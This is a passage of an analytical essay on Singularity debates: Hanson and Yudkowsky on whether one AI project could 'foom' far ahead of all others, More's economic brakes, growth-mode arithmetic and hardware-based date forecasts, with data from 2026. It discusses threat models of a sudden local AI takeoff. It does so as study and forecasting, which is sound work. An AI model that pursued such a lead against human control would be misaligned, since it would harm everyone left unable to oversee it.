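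Hanson's main premise was that problems get harder at least as fast as the problem-solver improves. The most direct test so far comes from pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI published its base models' loss over time, which measures how badly they predict unseen text, in this case the company's own code. METR, which evaluates AI models, used these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) to calculate that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power and data, would have suggested a slowdown.

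This is strong early evidence for an intelligence explosion. If easy improvements were running out faster than researchers' abilities grew, progress should not have sped up when AI took over more of the work. But r can't be calculated from this figure without knowing how much the research effort grew over the same months, counting people, AI agents and computing power together. If it grew more than sevenfold, each unit of effort produced less progress than before, as happened with chips, and the acceleration will last only while the effort keeps growing. Hanson also found changes in the rate of progress in the history of human growth, and expected to see another. An explosion would require the rate to keep rising, which less than a year of data cannot show. OpenAI thinks it conceivable that AI will bring a rapid series of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it has in mathematics.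 If the rate of improvement then multiplied again without a matching rise in human effort and hardware, that would be strong evidence against Hanson's premise.

His claim that intelligence grows socially has held up better. Nobody has built the isolated seed AI imagined in 1998. Large numbers of AI agents now do AI research inside companies, running on models that large teams trained and chips that other companies designed and made. Hanson and Yudkowsky returned in 2008 to the separate question of whether one such company could still far outpace all the others.

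## Would one AI project pull far ahead of all others?

In 2008, ten years after their exchange on the extropians list, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued again in a long series of posts on Overcoming Bias, the blog they then shared. Both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century and that growth would then speed up enormously. They disagreed about how widely the growth would spread. Yudkowsky expected one project to outgrow the rest of the world in a sudden local takeoff, which he called "foom". Hanson expected many projects to grow together by trading with and copying one another.

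*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts, the transcript of a live debate the two men held in 2011, and a summary by the writer Kaj Sotala. According to the summary, Hanson gave less than a 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would change without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, while Yudkowsky gave it more than 10%.

### UberTool

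Hanson began with an imaginary firm, UberTool Corp. Some tools help people make better tools, which can in turn improve the first ones, so a set of tools sometimes improves rapidly as a group. UberTool has identified such a set and asks a venture capitalist to invest millions in developing it. The firm may sell a few minor patents, but it will keep its main improvements to itself and use them to make its own tool developers more productive. It plans to keep working in private until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries.

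With so much to gain, even a tiny chance of success might justify investing in UberTool, but Hanson asked what could persuade the investor that it had even that chance. Bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and he counted no more than three in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. Other firms also buy one another's tools and copy one another's ideas. UberTool gives up most of that trade, so to pull ahead, its own team would have to out-invent the rest of the world combined.

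Hanson thought the engineer Douglas Engelbart's team had come close to trying this. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would speed up their own improvement. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up, and its tools had not made it radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped Engelbart much. Most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually build up across a large community of builders and users.

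Yudkowsky answered that the investor should look for an innovation on the scale of the first animal brains or human brains. He considered even farming too low a standard, and he was shocked that Hanson would treat Engelbart's mouse as comparable to a bigger prefrontal cortex. The mouse helped Engelbart's engineers work, but they still had the same brains. Engelbart's failure is therefore evidence that excellent tools do not let a small team pull far ahead of everyone else, but it doesn't show what would happen if the tool itself did the inventing.

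### Many small improvements

Hanson also listed factors that affect the size of the winner's lead in any race to make a better product, from lawnmowers to mobile phones. The winner may finish far ahead if quality depends on a few crucial choices, or if each win makes the next one easier. Competitors stay close if they need inputs from one another, learn one another's secrets, work to the same standards or own shares in each other's firms. Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list and added several, including "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes a resource for its next improvement.

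Hanson expected the factors that keep AI projects close together to outweigh those that let one pull ahead. He read the research on innovation as showing that most of the value comes from many small improvements, and that having more users and builders generally helps. He compared a mind to New York. Someone could find many flaws in its road and subway layout and build a better-planned city in the desert, but few people would move there, because a city's strength lies mostly in its people and the many specific things they do. A new AI with a brilliant design but little knowledge would be in the same position.

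In 2011 both men agreed that, other things being equal, faster improvement makes a local takeoff more likely. To see why, suppose the leader is three months ahead and its rivals follow the same path at the same pace.

| Capability doubles every | Leader is ahead by a factor of about |
|---|---|
| Year | 1.2 |
| Month | 8 |
| Week | 8,000 |

Hanson guessed that an economy of machine minds would double in size every week to month. At that pace, a three-month lag would leave followers far behind, so his forecast of shared growth holds only if the lag also shrinks. The lag might shrink, because machines that speed up invention could also speed up copying.

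### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky took his main evidence from human evolution. Natural selection produced increasingly complex animals, but the process itself hardly ever improved, and it needs millions of years to produce a complex new design. A human programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

The change that made this possible was small in evolutionary terms. Humans and chimpanzees separated about five million years ago, share about 95% of their DNA and have almost the same brain areas. A chimpanzee's brain has about a quarter of the volume of a human's, but four chimpanzees cannot do the work of one person. Yudkowsky concluded that a modest change in a mind's design can greatly increase its ability, and that diminishing returns do not set in before the human level.

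Yudkowsky answered Hanson with an imaginary dialogue set before humans took over the planet. In it, a sceptic who reasons much as Hanson did wrongly predicts that hominids will not get far ahead of other apes. The sceptic argues that chimpanzees share 95% of the hominids' genes, so they should be 95% as good at trading ideas. Even if chimpanzees are worse at everything, the sceptic adds, hominids should still gain from trading with them, by the law of comparative advantage.

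Hanson replied that useful genes hardly ever cross between species, so chimpanzees could not copy the change in human brains. People do copy one another's innovations, which has limited how much the first group to have one could gain from it. He later added that humans got ahead mainly through culture, which lets people accumulate what others have learned, and that this required no great advantage in brain design. He pressed Yudkowsky to explain why one AI's discoveries would not soon spread to other AIs.

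Yudkowsky replied that AIs would be more like separate species than like people. Each AI project he knew of in 2008 had its own design, and its programs learned from scratch. Even two copies of the same program that each saw an apple for the first time would form different internal concepts of it, so neither could simply load the other's thoughts. Sharing thoughts would be harder still between programs with different designs, which could also make little use of improvements to one another's code. Each AI's gains, and any further gains built on them, would therefore stay with that AI.

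Hanson thought the variety of approaches to AI was a sign of a young technology. Inventors once tried steam-powered cars and mail sent through pneumatic tubes before each industry settled on a few standards. Once AI developers settled on standards too, he argued, those who shared improvements would beat those who worked alone. This was the easiest point in the debate to test, because the result would show in the AI industry well before any takeoff.

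### Architecture or content

By December 2008 Hanson had traced the dispute to how much a mind's architecture matters compared with its content. Architecture is the basic design, the features that are hardest to change separately, and content is the many small, separable things the mind knows and can do. If AIs improve mainly by accumulating content, many developers can share and sell it, and a better design gives only a small lead. If architecture matters most, one project might find an insight, use the improved AI to find the next, and pull far ahead of the others.

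Hanson argued that twenty insights that each doubled an AI's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million. He considered this nowhere near enough, because the AI would start with less ability than one person and would have to surpass billions of people, which he guessed would take growth of over twenty orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky objected that he did not expect all of that growth within a week. He imagined that some years of work would bring the AI to a critical point. It would then improve by two to six orders of magnitude until it could build molecular machines, which would bring several more.

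In the live debate that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Yudkowsky guessed that researchers needed about ten more major insights into intelligence. He compared intelligence to a car, a single machine with a function, while Hanson compared it to a city. Before the debate, 45 people in the audience sided with Yudkowsky and 40 with Hanson. Afterwards, 32 sided with Yudkowsky and 33 with Hanson, and many more were undecided.

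Yudkowsky said it would count against his view if an AI that rewrites itself climbed steeply to the level of a very smart human and then stopped. It would also count against his view if programmers could push an AI smoothly past the human level without it coming to understand its own workings and taking off, or if specialised AIs formed an economy in which they traded skills and improved only collectively. He allowed that programmers might push an AI smoothly as far as average human ability, though this too would count against his view to some degree.

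Hanson asked for evidence of "a dense sequence of powerful architectural AI insights", whether in AI research or in natural selection. In 2013 he added that until people saw substantial self-improvement in AI, forecasters should rely mostly on concepts economists had already tested on other kinds of growth.

### Szabo on specialisation

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist from extropian circles who designed a forerunner of Bitcoin, doubted that a general intelligence could compete with specialised machines. The modern economy depends on extreme specialisation, and Szabo argued that machines follow the same pattern. Engineers mechanised arithmetic, then logic, accounting and typesetting, and each had its own period of explosive growth, while intelligence in general had none. Even if somebody built a general intelligence, he wrote, "the specialized machines would soundly beat it in the marketplace",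 so on this view no single system could take over the economy.

An early reply to Szabo was that customers want generality, since a search engine that could answer any question would always have users. In 2008, Yudkowsky had already given a deeper reason to expect generality. He doubted that a machine could match a human at a job such as biological research without having a whole mind, which could then learn many other jobs. He compared a machine that could do only one such job to an economy that can make toasters but not light bulbs.

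Szabo also thought that computers could make almost no sense of human knowledge in sources such as Wikipedia. Language models have since learned from such text, and the same few models now write software, prove theorems and answer medical questions. A developer can also spread the cost of training one general model across all the jobs the model does, an advantage missing from Szabo's argument.

This removes one obstacle to a local takeoff without making one likely, because several companies can own general models.

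### Later verdicts

Yudkowsky has claimed that events went even further in his direction than he had argued they would. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind released AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games, and surpassed earlier programs. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 essay that scores both men's predictions, quotes Yudkowsky as saying that the program discarded centuries of accumulated human skill and played better as a result. Hanson considered this very weak evidence because he had always allowed that narrow tools could improve quickly without much content.

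In a later discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky said that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had a simpler architecture and generalised more widely than he had expected, while Hanson had expected nothing like it to exist. Yudkowsky has also conceded that developers might reach human ability or somewhat beyond by adding computing power, without the self-improvement he had once thought necessary. That weakens the case for a local takeoff, because a project that needs vast amounts of hardware cannot easily start out small and unnoticed.

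*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* credits Yudkowsky with doubting CYC and with expecting AI to arrive before emulations of human brains, but sides with Hanson on the points that bear most on whether one project would pull far ahead. Developers settled on common standards, above all the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. An improvement to the transformer helps with speech and images as well as text. Developers can even average the internal numbers of two related models and get a sensible mixture, so the models don't have private languages for their "thoughts". Hanson also put more weight on hardware. Yudkowsky had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's, but progress since 2012 has depended on enormous growth in computing power.

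Yudkowsky blames that expense on researchers' limited understanding rather than on any basic fact about computers. He may be right about what is possible in principle. But whether one project pulls far ahead depends on how people actually build AI, and they have built it with more hardware than any small team could afford. The importance of human content is harder to judge. AlphaGo Zero learned without it, but language models, which are far more general, train on a large share of everything people have written.

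*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* puts Hanson slightly ahead overall. A reader's comment on the essay suggests postponing judgement on most of the questions, because both men's main predictions are about a later stage of AI.

Hanson has kept to his view. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* disputes his later argument that single innovations are typically tiny compared with the world economy. It replies that past trends are useful for correcting a known bias, such as people's tendency to underestimate how long their projects will take, but that they do not limit what can happen in general. Hanson has also taken part in a debate that its host planned as a follow-up to the one in 2008. In *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*, the host describes Hanson's position as a lattice of connected claims, each with its own supporting studies, and a single development is unlikely to overturn such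 a position.

Some defenders of a local takeoff now base their case on a method that nobody has discovered yet. *Foom & Doom 1* expects a fairly simple "core of intelligence", far more powerful than language models, that would need very little further research to become superhuman. The takeoff would then be sharp and local even without self-improvement. The paper guesses that such AI is probably 5 to 25 years away, and acknowledges that language models developed very differently. Their history therefore neither refutes nor supports this forecast.

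### The leading developers in late 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest public models. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are months behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight models trailed the best public closed models by about three months. Epoch AI, a research group, put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

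These figures leave out the stronger models that the leading companies have not released, so the true lead may be longer than three months. Outsiders cannot say by how much, and the followers may be holding models back as well.

Events have not matched Yudkowsky's list of outcomes well. Developers have improved AI step by step to well beyond human ability in mathematics, and no single project has left the others behind. The economy of specialised AIs that Yudkowsky attributed to Hanson has not appeared either, since a few general models handle most tasks. But improvements have spread between projects, as Hanson predicted, which has kept the leaders close together.

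A leader's advantage in ability can grow even if followers stay the same number of months behind. METR calculated, from OpenAI's models alone, that pretraining loss has recently fallen seven times faster than before. If the whole field has sped up as much, three months now bring as much progress on that measure as 21 months did between 2022 and 2025. Followers who stay three months behind would then be much further behind in ability than they used to be. Hanson's forecast depends on copying speeding up along with invention, and a few recent measurements of the lag cannot show whether it has.

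The leading companies use their AI tools to improve those tools, as UberTool planned to do, but they also sell them and depend on others for chips, electricity and money. This makes it hard for any of them to withdraw from the market and improve its AI in private. A local takeoff would look more likely if one company could afford to keep its best models for its own research, and its rivals then fell further behind each month.

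## How fast could superintelligence change the economy?

Vinge thought that if a superintelligence appeared without warning, the post-human era could begin within a month or two, or even a day or two. In a 1998 comment, Max More doubted that human-level AI would quickly become superintelligent. He also argued that even a sudden superintelligence would change the world gradually.

### More's Surge

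Max More wrote that a superintelligence needs money, as well as people, companies and other machines to work with. Its ideas have to become products, buildings and organisations before they affect anyone's life. Most of the organisations it deals with will be slower, and because they run most of the economy, it will usually have to work at their pace. It will speed them up a little, which will speed up everyone else too. More also remarked that computer scientists find it easier than economists to imagine the world being transformed overnight.

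In More's account, the size of the effect depends on how many superintelligences there are and how far they outperform everyone else. One or a few would hardly change the pace of the whole economy. He thought superintelligence would most likely come from people and machines working ever more closely together. In that case it could spread quickly and have a larger effect, though "the stickiness of economic forces and institutions" would still hold it back. As an exception, he allowed that physical change could be fast if mature robots and nanotechnology, machines that build things molecule by molecule, existed before superintelligence did.

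His example was the computer, which businesses had used for decades before anyone could see much effect on productivity. More and Kurzweil discussed the same delay in the 2002 interview. More said it had ended only in the mid-1990s, when companies reorganised their work around the machines. He complained that most forecasts cover only the technology and leave out economics, politics, culture and psychology. Kurzweil answered that two world wars and the Great Depression had barely disturbed the long-run trend, and he compared legal and ethical obstacles to stones in a river that the water flows around. That is a good reply to somebody who expects progress to stop, but More expected it to accelerate without a break, and such a steady trend gives no sign of sudden jumps upward either.

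More has kept to this view. In remarks reprinted in 33rd Square's *Max More On Transhumanism And The Singularity* (2012), he called the Singularity "a little bit too 'singular'" because it seems to assume that many different technologies take off together at the same pace. He returned to the subject in 2025 with two essays in his online newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*.

The June essay, "Putting Brakes on the Singularity", describes several kinds of brake. Some are economic, because a company can't replace its equipment, business model and working habits all at once. More cites electrification and the personal computer as historical cases. Electrification suits his argument well, because factory owners at first just replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor, and the big gains came decades later, after they had rebuilt their factories around many small motors. Others are organisational.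 A firm may buy software for sharing customer contacts and then find that its salespeople don't trust one another enough to share their leads. Countries also regulate AI differently, which slows its spread across borders, and people may distrust a new technology or resent the changes it brings.

The August essay, "The Non-Singular Singularity", separates accelerating change from an intelligence explosion and from a horizon beyond which nobody can predict the future. More asks whether people could keep the acceleration and avoid the other two. A reader answered that even the acceleration was doubtful, since American productivity grew by 110% between 1950 and 1985 but by only 79% over the next 35 years, and by 39% between 1990 and 2005 but only 21% over the next 15. The reader's claim that productivity always grows more in the earlier of two equal periods is wrong, because it grew faster in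 the decade after 1995 than in the decade before. Someone, apparently More, conceded in reply that economic growth had not been speeding up, and added that AI might change this but that "so far we have seen no sign".

### Friction and diffusion

Gregory Benford, a physicist and novelist, made a similar point in his 1998 comment when he wrote, "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term". A resistive term is the part of an equation that represents friction. Benford had in mind breakdowns, power failures and the hostility of people left behind. He expected a small group to advance beyond everyone else's view while most of humanity barely noticed, but to still depend on the rest of the world for physical power.

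His claim holds mathematically only if friction increases faster than the force driving growth. If a resistive term bI³, where b is the strength of the friction, is subtracted from the earlier equation for runaway growth, dI/dt = cI², growth levels off at I = c/b. If the term is only bI, anything already larger than b/c still runs away. Friction from envy might increase fast enough if people grow more hostile as the gap widens, but friction from a fixed rate of breakdowns would not.

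Vinge agreed with Benford that nothing would become infinite, but he expected that superhuman minds would soon have their own infrastructure and need little from those who stayed behind. He told More only that he still thought the transition would be very fast, and that he hoped for a slow one because it would be much safer.

Anders Sandberg, who treated the question most carefully, reasoned that the leaders' advantage keeps growing if new technology builds on old technology faster than it spreads. Technology spreads when people trade, publish their results or copy one another. The share of people who use a new product usually follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off when nearly everyone has it. For the products Sandberg looked at, the time from development to wide use had been getting shorter. In the 1980s, when hardly anyone but the rich had a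 mobile phone, Swedes called it "yuppie-nalle", the yuppie's teddy bear. They still used the name in 1998, but by then owning one was no longer a sign of status.

Sandberg also described what slows growth at the frontier. A product that few people can afford earns less than one with a mass market. Even an advanced factory takes time to reconfigure and test, and people need time to adapt. As knowledge accumulates, a project needs specialists from more fields, so a small group can't get far ahead in everything. He guessed that the smallest group able to keep developing new technology indefinitely is between a small nation and the whole world economy in size.

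His analysis supports More's point about the limits but weakens the argument from history. If technologies spread faster than they used to, the decades that electricity and computers took are a poor guide to how long the next delay will last. Vinge went further and predicted "throw-away" infrastructure, so much better and so easy to install that owners would have to adopt it no matter how much they had invested in the old kind. AI partly fits this description. Most people can use it on a phone or computer they already own, but companies still have to reorganise their work to benefit from it.

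On the extropians list, Hal Finney imagined laboratories producing new ideas far faster than society could adopt them. Some people would push ahead while others held back, and he called the resulting strain "social shear". Hanson replied that economic growth had long worked this way, since people have always had more ideas than they can carry out.

### If only the thinking gets faster

A formula that computer engineers know as Amdahl's law makes More's argument more exact. It serves here only as an illustration, since More did not use it. Suppose that thinking takes up a share s of the time a project needs, and that thinking becomes k times faster while everything else takes as long as before. The whole project then becomes faster by a factor of

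1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If thinking takes up half of a project's time (s = 0.5) and becomes a thousand times faster (k = 1,000), the project takes just over half as long as before. A ten-year project would still take at least five years however large k became, because building, testing and waiting for permission would be no faster. If thinking takes up 90% of the time (s = 0.9), the project can speed up by at most a factor of ten, so the same ten-year project could take little more than a year.

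| Share of time spent thinking | Speed-up if thinking is 10 times faster | If 1,000 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

The obvious reply is that s can change. Simulation turns physical work into thinking. An engineer who trusts a computer model of a car, for example, needs fewer crash tests. Vinge had based his expectation of great speed on simulation from the start, and Finney added that computers would run larger and more realistic models than any a human mind can hold. In mathematics, where AI has advanced furthest, s is already close to 1. Robots could also speed up the remaining physical work. If they made the physical half of the ten-year project five times faster, and thinking became a thousand times faster, the project would take about a year. A superintelligence might also need fewer experiments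 because it would choose them better.

The more extreme forecasts of 1998 relied on nanotechnology. Yudkowsky wrote on the list that the Singularity would come between one hour and one year after the first mind with superhuman scientific ability. He trusted Eric Drexler, the leading advocate of nanotechnology, for the physical side of this forecast, and admitted that he had only an amateur's grasp of it. Bostrom agreed that a superintelligence should be able to develop nanotechnology quickly. But he thought that without superintelligence, it would take several years before most things were made with nanotechnology, because complex machines are so hard to design. More's exception was for nanotechnology developed before superintelligence. If a superintelligence has to invent it, the early steps still depend on existing laboratories and suppliers, so the forecast of an hour has little support.

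The formula estimates how long one project takes but ignores how many projects run at once, so it may understate the advocates' case. If people can copy a capable mind cheaply, a million copies can work on a million projects, and the economy may produce far more even though no single project finishes much sooner. Hanson based his forecast on such cheap copies.

### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson accepted much of More's case against Vinge. In his 1998 comment, he argued that a smarter or faster mind brings a one-time drop in the cost of some kinds of production, which raises the world's output but, however large the rise, does not make the economy grow faster from then on. He found little in economics to connect growth rates directly with intelligence or processor speed.

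Yet Hanson expected a larger change than any More described. In June 1998, three months before the debate with Vinge, he told the extropians list in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998) that the world economy was doubling every 15 years and might, within about 50 years, move to a doubling time of between one month and four years. His evidence was past growth. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998), he fitted estimates of world output over two million years with a small number of steady growth rates, each far faster than the one before. Hanson's 2008 essay in IEEE Spectrum, *Economics Of The Singularity*, gives the figures in round numbers.

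| Way of life | Economy doubled about every | Speed-up over the previous rate | Number of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | 250,000 years | | 9 |
| Farming | 900 years | 250-fold | 7 |
| Industry | 15 years | 60-fold | 10 by 2008 |

If the next jump resembles the last two, growth will speed up by a factor of 60 to 250. Hanson concluded in the essay that the economy would then take between a week and a month to double. Dividing a 15-year doubling time by 60 to 250 gives three weeks to three months. The shorter range seems to come from his earlier paper, whose preferred model treats the industrial economy as still approaching its full speed, a doubling every 6.3 years. When a reader of the economist Arnold Kling's blog asked what a monthly doubling could mean, Kling (2008) answered that the world would produce twice as much real stuff each month as the month before. He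 added that the growth of the last fifty years would have seemed just as ridiculous in 1500.

Hanson thought only a very general innovation could do this. Farming, mining, energy, transport and construction are each a small part of a rich economy, so by the speed-up formula, improving any one of them would have a limited effect. Even radical nanotechnology would mostly cut the cost of capital in manufacturing, which made up less than a tenth of American output. Human labour is different because about two thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages.

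Robin Hanson compared the effect of machine workers to a sea rising over a landscape. Tasks that machines do best lie under water, tasks that humans do best are on higher ground, and the sea rises as machines improve. So far, each rise has flooded a few jobs and made many of the remaining ones more valuable. But if machines came close to human ability in nearly everything, the water would reach a wide plateau, where a small further rise would flood a large number of jobs at once. Growth would then speed up for three reasons. Factories can make machine workers much faster than parents and schools can raise human ones. The cost of computing falls faster than the economy grows, so machine workers would keep getting cheaper. A faster-growing economy would also spend more on improving computers.

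Hanson stressed that an economic upheaval does not depend on machines becoming more intelligent than people, or on how fast their intelligence rises. A person could thus reject the intelligence explosion and still expect the upheaval within a few years of human-level AI.

The pattern is uncertain because it consists of two jumps, and the data for the earlier one are rough population estimates. Hanson tested his models by fitting them only to data from before 1900. One predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold, but his preferred model, which produced the weekly doubling times, predicted only 22-fold. In a more conservative calculation, he had machines replace workers and found that annual growth would rise from 4.3% to about 40%, doubling output roughly every two years. He also told readers of Overcoming Bias that the magazine had made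 his opening bolder than his draft, which had said only that such a break "may" come.

Kling objected to Hanson's proposed route, emulating individual human brains, because he doubted that an emulation that had never lived in a body could control one well enough to catch a baseball. AI developers have since taken a different route, but this does little to weaken the economic argument, which depends on cheap machines that can do most jobs, however people build them.

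Hanson and More disagree about who would set the pace of change. More assumed that a superintelligence would have to wait for slower organisations because they would remain dominant. Hanson expected competition to favour firms that put fast machine minds in charge, and to sideline slow human committees and regulators. He also expected goods to be made close to their buyers, since long-distance transport would take too long in an economy that doubled every month. The limits More described come largely from people, so they would weaken as machines took over more of the decisions. Governments could still preserve those limits by law, which is a reason to take More's point about regulation more seriously than Hanson did.

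### Weak links

Economists who study AI today have developed More's position further than he did. Charles Jones accepts that AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era and will keep improving very rapidly, but he expects it to add only modestly to economic growth in the medium term, according to Conversable Economist's *growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) discusses a paper by Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and explosive growth might become detectable some time after 2100.

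One argument against rapid change is that production is a chain of tasks, and its weakest links limit total output. If half of all tasks became instantaneous while the other half stayed at human speed, output could at most double. The main evidence comes from computers. Their share of national income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, according to MBI Deep Dives' *The Slow Singularity*, even though computing power grew enormously. If computers could have replaced everything else in production, their share should have risen. But they became abundant and cheap, and most of the income went to whatever was still scarce.

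Daron Acemoglu projects that AI will raise American productivity by 0.71% over ten years, while Anton Korinek's scenarios reach growth of 18% a year. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* puts the difference at 25-fold, but this compares a ten-year total with an annual rate. Growth of 18% a year would make an economy more than five times as large after ten years, so the gap is much wider. Even Korinek's fastest scenario would double the economy about every four years, which is at the slow end of the range Hanson gave in June 1998.

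Hanson and Jones could agree about the mechanism and still make opposite forecasts, because the result depends on how many tasks machines still can't do. In Hanson's scenario, many tasks are about equally hard to automate, so machines take them over almost all at once. AI's progress so far has been uneven, which fits Jones's forecast better because weak links, the unautomated tasks that limit output, remain for longer.

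### Adoption and revenue in 2026

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau surveys, and that the share is rising gradually. Among computing and publishing firms, it is above 60%. In *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), the consulting firm McKinsey found that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, a share that had stopped rising. This is the delay More described between having a tool and learning to earn much with it.

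The delay is visible in programming, where AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, according to research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, September 2026). Downloads did not rise to match. By the speed-up formula, the first two figures would fit together if writing code took a little over a third of the effort behind a release, since making that part 2.8 times faster would make the whole 1.3 times faster. The rest of the effort would go on jobs such as deciding what to build, testing and review. Weak demand for downloads also limits the benefit, because people gain little from software they have no use for.

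Vinge suggested in his reply to Sandberg that people could recognise an approaching Singularity by true, persistent technological unemployment, rather than jobs moving to new sectors. That has not appeared. Lichtenberg's *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* compares 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI with 319,000 new construction jobs at data centres, which looks like jobs moving to a new sector. It also reports that the bank Goldman Sachs considers the wave of layoffs delayed rather than cancelled. In a few industries that use AI heavily, output per worker is rising fast while payrolls shrink, and Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026) cites Goldman research suggesting that wider job losses tend not to come until a recession. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson has calculated that American productivity rose by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double its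 earlier average of 1.4%, and he credits AI. One good year can have many causes, but More's remark that there was "no sign" of faster growth is harder to defend now than when he made it.

The AI companies' own revenue has grown much faster than the economy. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier (*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...*, Fortune, November 2026). OpenAI took in $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier (*OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, The Next Web, November 2026). Their combined revenue is roughly a thousandth of the world economy.

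Hanson had written that a new growth mode might exist on a small scale long before it showed in total growth, and that people could recognise it by its speed. Anthropic's revenue doubled about every three to four months over that year, close to the doubling times his historical pattern implies. But he also warned that fast-growing sectors almost always slow down when they reach the limits of the wider economy. Anthropic's growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and OpenAI's annualised revenue was flat through October and November, according to *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (Fortune, December 2026). The companies also need money on the scale More predicted. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure.

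Something that makes up a thousandth of the world economy needs only ten doublings to equal all of it. At Anthropic's slower recent pace of one doubling about every five and a half months, that would take about four and a half years. A small share today is therefore weak evidence against a large change soon. This calculation is not a forecast, since sales to other businesses can't make up an entire economy and growth is already slowing.

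The weak-link argument supports the same caution. If machines take over an economy's tasks one by one, most of the gain comes with the last tasks, as in the table of speed-ups. Growth may therefore look ordinary for years and then rise steeply, so both More and Hanson would have predicted modest effects at the stage reached in 2026.

More's historical cases also leave out technology that can reorganise a business itself. People had to redesign factories around electric motors and work out how offices should use personal computers, which delayed the effects of both. A superintelligence could plan the reorganisation, write the software and train the staff, though it would still need the owners' consent. If companies still take years to reorganise when AI can do most of the work, More's brakes are as strong as he thought. If the delay shrinks because firms that wait for human committees lose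 customers to firms that don't, the economy is moving towards the one Hanson described.

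## Can anyone predict when the Singularity will come, or what follows it?

Advocates of the Singularity often said that they could predict its date from trends in technology. Many also said that nobody could know anything about the world after it. Either claim could be true without the other, and critics inside the movement disputed both.

### Dates from computer hardware

The usual way to predict a date was to estimate the computing power of a human brain, then extend the trend in computer prices until a machine that powerful became affordable. In the extropians' FAQ, Dani Eder, Peter McCluskey and Robert Munafo multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 1,000 connections each and 1,000 signals a second to get a brain capacity of 10¹⁷ bits per second. In 1998, the cost of hiring one engineer would buy about 100 personal computers, which together had roughly 1/50,000 of that capacity. If the computing power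 a dollar buys doubles every two years, the same money would buy the computing power of a brain in about 32 years, around 2030. They gave 2035 as the most common guess for the near edge of the Singularity.

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, relied on the same trend and described how little anyone knew about the brain's computing power. At a 1992 workshop, most participants thought computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of it. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most researchers believed, which could make the gap as large as ten billion-fold. At one doubling every two years, closing a thousandfold gap takes 20 years and closing a ten-billion-fold gap takes 66, so this disagreement alone spread the date for matching the brain's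 raw power from 2012 to 2058. Vinge also expected the software to need many false starts, so he thought self-aware machines would come only after hardware had substantially surpassed the brain.

Yudkowsky's dates moved for much the same reason. In January 2001 a correspondent recalled that the expected year had gone from 2035 to 2025 and then to 2008. Yudkowsky replied that his range still went up to 2020, but that 2025 now seemed "ridiculously far beyond" the expected date. His main reason was that he thought he had worked out how to build a self-improving AI on a cluster of ordinary computers. He had also decided that the brain uses most of its parallel power to make up for slow neurons, and cut his estimate of the computing power needed by three or four orders of magnitude. If computing power doubles every two years, that cut alone brings the date forward by 20 to 27 years, about the gap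 between 2035 and 2008.

### Kurzweil's curve and More's doubts

Kurzweil did more than the others to turn the trend into mathematics. In the exchange that More and Kurzweil published in 2002, he assumed that computing power, V, rises in proportion to what people know about building computers, W. He also assumed that computers add to this knowledge at a rate proportional to their power:

V = c₁W  and  dW/dt = c₂V

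where c₁ and c₂ are constants. Together these assumptions make both quantities grow exponentially. Kurzweil then added that spending on computers also grows exponentially, which makes the growth rate itself rise. He called the result a double exponential, and said that the doubling time of computing power had fallen from three years early in the twentieth century to one year by 2002. The curve he fitted to the century's machines was

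log₁₀ C = 6 × 3.4^((y − 1900)/100) − 11

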